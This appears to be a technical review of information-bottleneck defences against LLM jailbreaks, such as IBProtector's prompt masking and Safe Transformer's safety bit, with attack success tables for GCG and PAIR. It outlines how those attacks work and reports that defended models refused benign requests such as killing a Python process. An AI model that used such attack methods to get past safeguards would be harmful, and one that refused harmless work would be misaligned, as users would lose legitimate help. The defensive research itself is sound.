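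1. A small language model, TinyLlama, reads the prompt. An added layer gives each token a probability πₜ of staying in. Together they form the extractor.
2. The extractor draws 1 or 0 for each token with that probability and puts a full stop wherever it drew 0.
3. The protected model, which stays frozen, reads the masked prompt X̃, and the loss compares its predictions with the expected answer.
4. The gradient passes back through the frozen model and changes only the extractor, usually just its last layer and the added one.

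For the draws of 0 or 1, the backward pass uses an approximation that treats each draw as a continuous value. The loss for the answer is

−Σ log p(Yₜ | X̃, Y₍<ₜ₎) + Σ D_KL[ p(· | X̃, Y₍<ₜ₎) ‖ p(· | X, Y₍<ₜ₎) ].

The first term rewards the expected answer, which for a harmful prompt is a refusal. The second keeps the model's predictions close to those for the full prompt, which helps preserve its answers to ordinary requests. The two terms conflict on a successful jailbreak, because the full prompt leads the model to comply.

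The extractor scores each token using only the text up to that point. If a long document comes before the question, the extractor must select which details to keep without access to the question.

### What the mask penalty limits

For the compression term, Liu and colleagues use

Σ [ πₜ ln(πₜ/r) + (1 − πₜ) ln((1 − πₜ)/(1 − r)) ],

with r = 0.5. This resembles the penalty in the variational bottleneck, with coin tosses in place of Gaussians. Keeping a token for certain costs ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and so does removing it for certain. A probability of 0.5 costs nothing. The default penalty therefore rewards random masking, not shorter prompts. At r = 0.1, keeping a token for certain would cost 2.30 nats and removing it only 0.11. But low values of r could make the masked prompt meaningless to the protected model, which then replied that the request was unclear.

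The penalty used by Liu and colleagues limits only what the pattern of masking reveals. They derive it as an upper bound on I(X;X_sub) by assuming that X_sub depends on the prompt only through the mask, but X_sub also contains the prompt's own words. The bound fails, for example, when the prompt is a single token, "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and π is 0.5. The penalty is then 0, but the masked prompt reveals the token half the time, so I(X;X_sub) is 0.5 bits.

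Another term penalises jumps in πₜ between neighbouring tokens to keep phrases whole. The compression appears mild in practice. By two measures of text similarity, the masked jailbreak prompts were about as close to the originals as prompts with a tenth of their tokens masked at random.

### Results on harmful and ordinary prompts

Liu and colleagues protected two open chat models, Vicuna-13B and LLaMA-2-7B, and tested them on 120 prompts from each of two attacks, GCG and PAIR. GCG appends an optimised string of mostly meaningless tokens to the request, while PAIR uses another language model to rewrite it. The researchers trained on 400 prompts from each attack and 400 ordinary trivia questions. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a list of refusals, such as "I'm sorry".

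The table gives the attack success rate (%, lower is better) and the percentage of 230 trivia questions that the model answered without a refusal phrase. SmoothLLM alters random characters, RA-LLM deletes random tokens, and Semantic Smooth summarises the prompt first.

| Model | Defence | PAIR | GCG | Trivia answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | None | 87.5 | 82.5 | 97.8 |
| Vicuna | Fine-tuning | 62.5 | 32.5 | 94.8 |
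| Vicuna | SmoothLLM | 68.3 | 24.2 | 90.9 |
| Vicuna | RA-LLM | 34.2 | 8.3 | 95.2 |
| Vicuna | Semantic Smooth | 20.0 | 1.7 | 95.7 |
| Vicuna | IBProtector | 19.2 | 1.7 | 96.5 |
| LLaMA-2 | None | 67.5 | 27.5 | 98.7 |
| LLaMA-2 | Fine-tuning | 47.5 | 12.5 | 97.0 |
| LLaMA-2 | SmoothLLM | 43.3 | 4.2 | 95.2 |
| LLaMA-2 | RA-LLM | 40.0 | 4.2 | 97.0 |
| LLaMA-2 | Semantic Smooth | 40.8 | 10.0 | 96.5 |
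| LLaMA-2 | IBProtector | 16.7 | 0.8 | 97.0 |

On Vicuna, the numbers of prompts that IBProtector and Semantic Smooth let through differ by one. On LLaMA-2 under PAIR, IBProtector let through 20 prompts and the next best defence let through 48, a gap of about four standard errors. SmoothLLM, RA-LLM and Semantic Smooth can combine the replies to several altered copies of a prompt, but Liu and colleagues ran each defence with a single copy.

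IBProtector had been trained on both of these attacks. On saved prompts from three other attacks, it cut attack success from 88.6% to 18.9% on Vicuna and from 29.0% to 0.7% on LLaMA-2. Fine-tuning on the same data cut it to 26.8% and 5.1%, respectively. The extractor's training therefore carried over to unfamiliar attacks, though plain fine-tuning did too.

Counting refusal phrases is a crude measure of harm. By that count, 67.5% of PAIR attacks on undefended LLaMA-2 succeeded, but GPT-4 rated the replies only 1.6 on average, on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. One PAIR prompt was only a question about how a content creator can reach a large audience online. The undefended model answered it, but after masking the model called the question unclear and potentially harmful, which the refusal count treats as a successful defence.

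The trivia results have a similar weakness, because they don't measure whether the answers were right. In one example, the mask cut "cornmeal" to "meal" and the model still correctly named hush puppies, a fried cornmeal snack. Trivia questions can often lose a few words because they contain several clues, but an instruction such as "Move the meeting from 3 to 4" cannot. Liu and colleagues report no tests on translation, arithmetic or code.

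Some of the protection may come from confusing the model. Replacing the full stops with random tokens reduced PAIR's success on LLaMA-2 to 1.7%, but it also reduced the share of trivia questions answered to 67.4%.

### Attacks on the defended system

Liu and colleagues also let PAIR rewrite 50 requests for up to 20 rounds against each defended system. On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 52% of the requests with IBProtector and 92% without a defence, and the average number of rounds it needed rose from 6.1 to 15.6 with IBProtector. On LLaMA-2, it succeeded on 36% with IBProtector and 52% without a defence, a difference of eight requests that could be due to chance. IBProtector clearly helps Vicuna, but the 52% success rate is still far above the 19.2% for saved prompts.

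PAIR relies on the model's replies, and none of the tests optimised a prompt using the extractor's gradients. The published procedure also draws a new random mask each time it is used, so a prompt that fails once might succeed on another try.

Independent evidence is scarce and less favourable. *EvoDefense* (2026) proposes a rival defence and includes IBProtector and Semantic Smooth as baselines. On four of its models, attacks succeeded more often against IBProtector than against Semantic Smooth in 17 of 20 comparisons, in one case by 85.8% to 35.8%. IBProtector did slightly better in all three comparisons on the newer Gemini-3-flash, and both defences reduced attack success to zero on Claude-4.5-haiku. Weak baselines would make the paper's own defence look better, but this gives no obvious reason to expect a bias between these two.

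Related defences also do poorly against attacks that rephrase a request. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports an average attack success of 13.3% with no defence and between 10.7% and 16.0% with five defences that alter or screen the prompt, none of which is IBProtector. Attack success rose in 11 of 30 model-defence combinations. Semantic Smooth, which mostly beat IBProtector in *EvoDefense*, had the highest average attack success of the five, so the ranking of these methods depends heavily on the attacks and models.

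### Compressing a hidden layer

The alternative is to put the bottleneck inside the model. *Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) inserts a module halfway through Llama-3.2-1B, a small chat model. The module produces a code with one safety bit, which should be 1 for a safe prompt and 0 for an unsafe one, and other bits meant to carry the content. A penalty pushes each content bit towards being 0 or 1 at random with equal probability, which limits how much information it can carry about the prompt.

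Training has two stages. In the first, the original model is frozen and the new encoder learns to classify 36,000 prompts as safe or unsafe. In the second, each of 9,000 harmless prompts appears twice, once with a helpful answer and the bit set to 1, and once with a refusal and the bit set to 0. Only the bit distinguishes the two inputs, so the upper layers learn to answer or refuse according to it.

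Average attack success across three sets of harmful questions, each with four prompt styles, fell from 24.1% to about 2.2%. Fine-tuning on the helpful answers alone gave 16.6%. But on XSTest, a benchmark of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, the share of safe prompts answered fell from 94.8% to about 32%. For example, the model refused "How can I kill a Python process?" Accuracy on school mathematics problems also fell, from 36.1% to 24.0%, even with the safety bit fixed at 1. Feng and colleagues suggest two causes: the training data had no mathematics, and the bottleneck may remove steps of reasoning.

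Compression probably doesn't produce the protection. When the model is in use, the content bits are drawn at random, independently of the prompt, so the code carries at most the one safety bit. The model still answers factual questions, and its answers don't change with the content bits, so the details of the prompt must reach the upper layers without passing through the code. When Feng and colleagues fixed the safety bit at 1, the model refused only 39% of unsafe XSTest prompts, compared with 42% for the original model and 99.5% when the classifier set the bit. The defence is in effect a safety classifier connected to a switch. On one set of questions, appending text to the prompt caused enough misclassifications for 18.6% to 20.4% of attacks to succeed, compared with 5.8% for plain fine-tuning.

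*The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) describes a simpler design for 7-billion-parameter chat models, in which a trained layer projects the hidden vectors into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs them. The design appears to have no penalty on information, and a vector of real numbers can still identify its input even with few dimensions.

### Cost, access and kinds of failure

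Compressing the prompt takes little time. IBProtector trains in 15 to 25 minutes, and answers took 4.9 seconds on average, compared with 4.6 without a defence and 9.3 with Semantic Smooth. Training requires a shared tokeniser and gradients from the protected model. The trained extractor only edits text, so it can also be used with a closed model, and Liu and colleagues report that one trained on Vicuna reduced PAIR's success on several other models. A bottleneck in a hidden layer requires access to the model's weights for both training and use, and each model needs its own.

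The failures also differ. Masking a prompt removes particular words, and an operator can read what is left. IBProtector relies on the protected model to recognise the harm in the remaining words, so it helps little with a model that would comply with the plain request. A bottleneck in a hidden layer can remove abilities that no one notices are missing without a separate test, as with the mathematics problems, although the safety bit is readable.

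*SecurityLingua* (Li, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids losing detail by adding to the prompt instead of cutting it. Its compressor extracts the apparent intention and places it in the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives first. The user's text stays intact, including anything an attacker has written. The compressor learns from 221,000 examples with a keep-or-discard label for each token, and uses no bottleneck penalty.

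### Bottleneck fine-tuning without an attacker

*Safe Transformer* appears to be the only work from 2025 or 2026 that fine-tunes a generative language model with a bottleneck penalty and tests it on adversarial prompts. Other recent methods have different aims. *Breaking Memorization Barriers in LLM Code Fine-Tuning via Information Bottleneck* (2025) adds a penalty to stop a code model memorising its training examples. *Revisiting LLM Reasoning via Information Bottleneck* changes one line of a reinforcement-learning loss to encourage varied choices at the tokens that matter most to success. *Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning* (2025) comes closer to robustness. It tests models that read images and text on 30 kinds of changed input, but the changes were not chosen to defeat the particular model. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes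 that a lower bottleneck loss means a more robust model.

*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) argues that a common fine-tuning penalty, the divergence between the fine-tuned model's predictions and the original model's, is already a bottleneck and should make the fine-tuned model ignore incidental phrasing. But the original model's predictions change with the prompt, so the penalty does not bound I(X;T). A fine-tuned model identical to the original would have a penalty of zero and be just as sensitive to phrasing.
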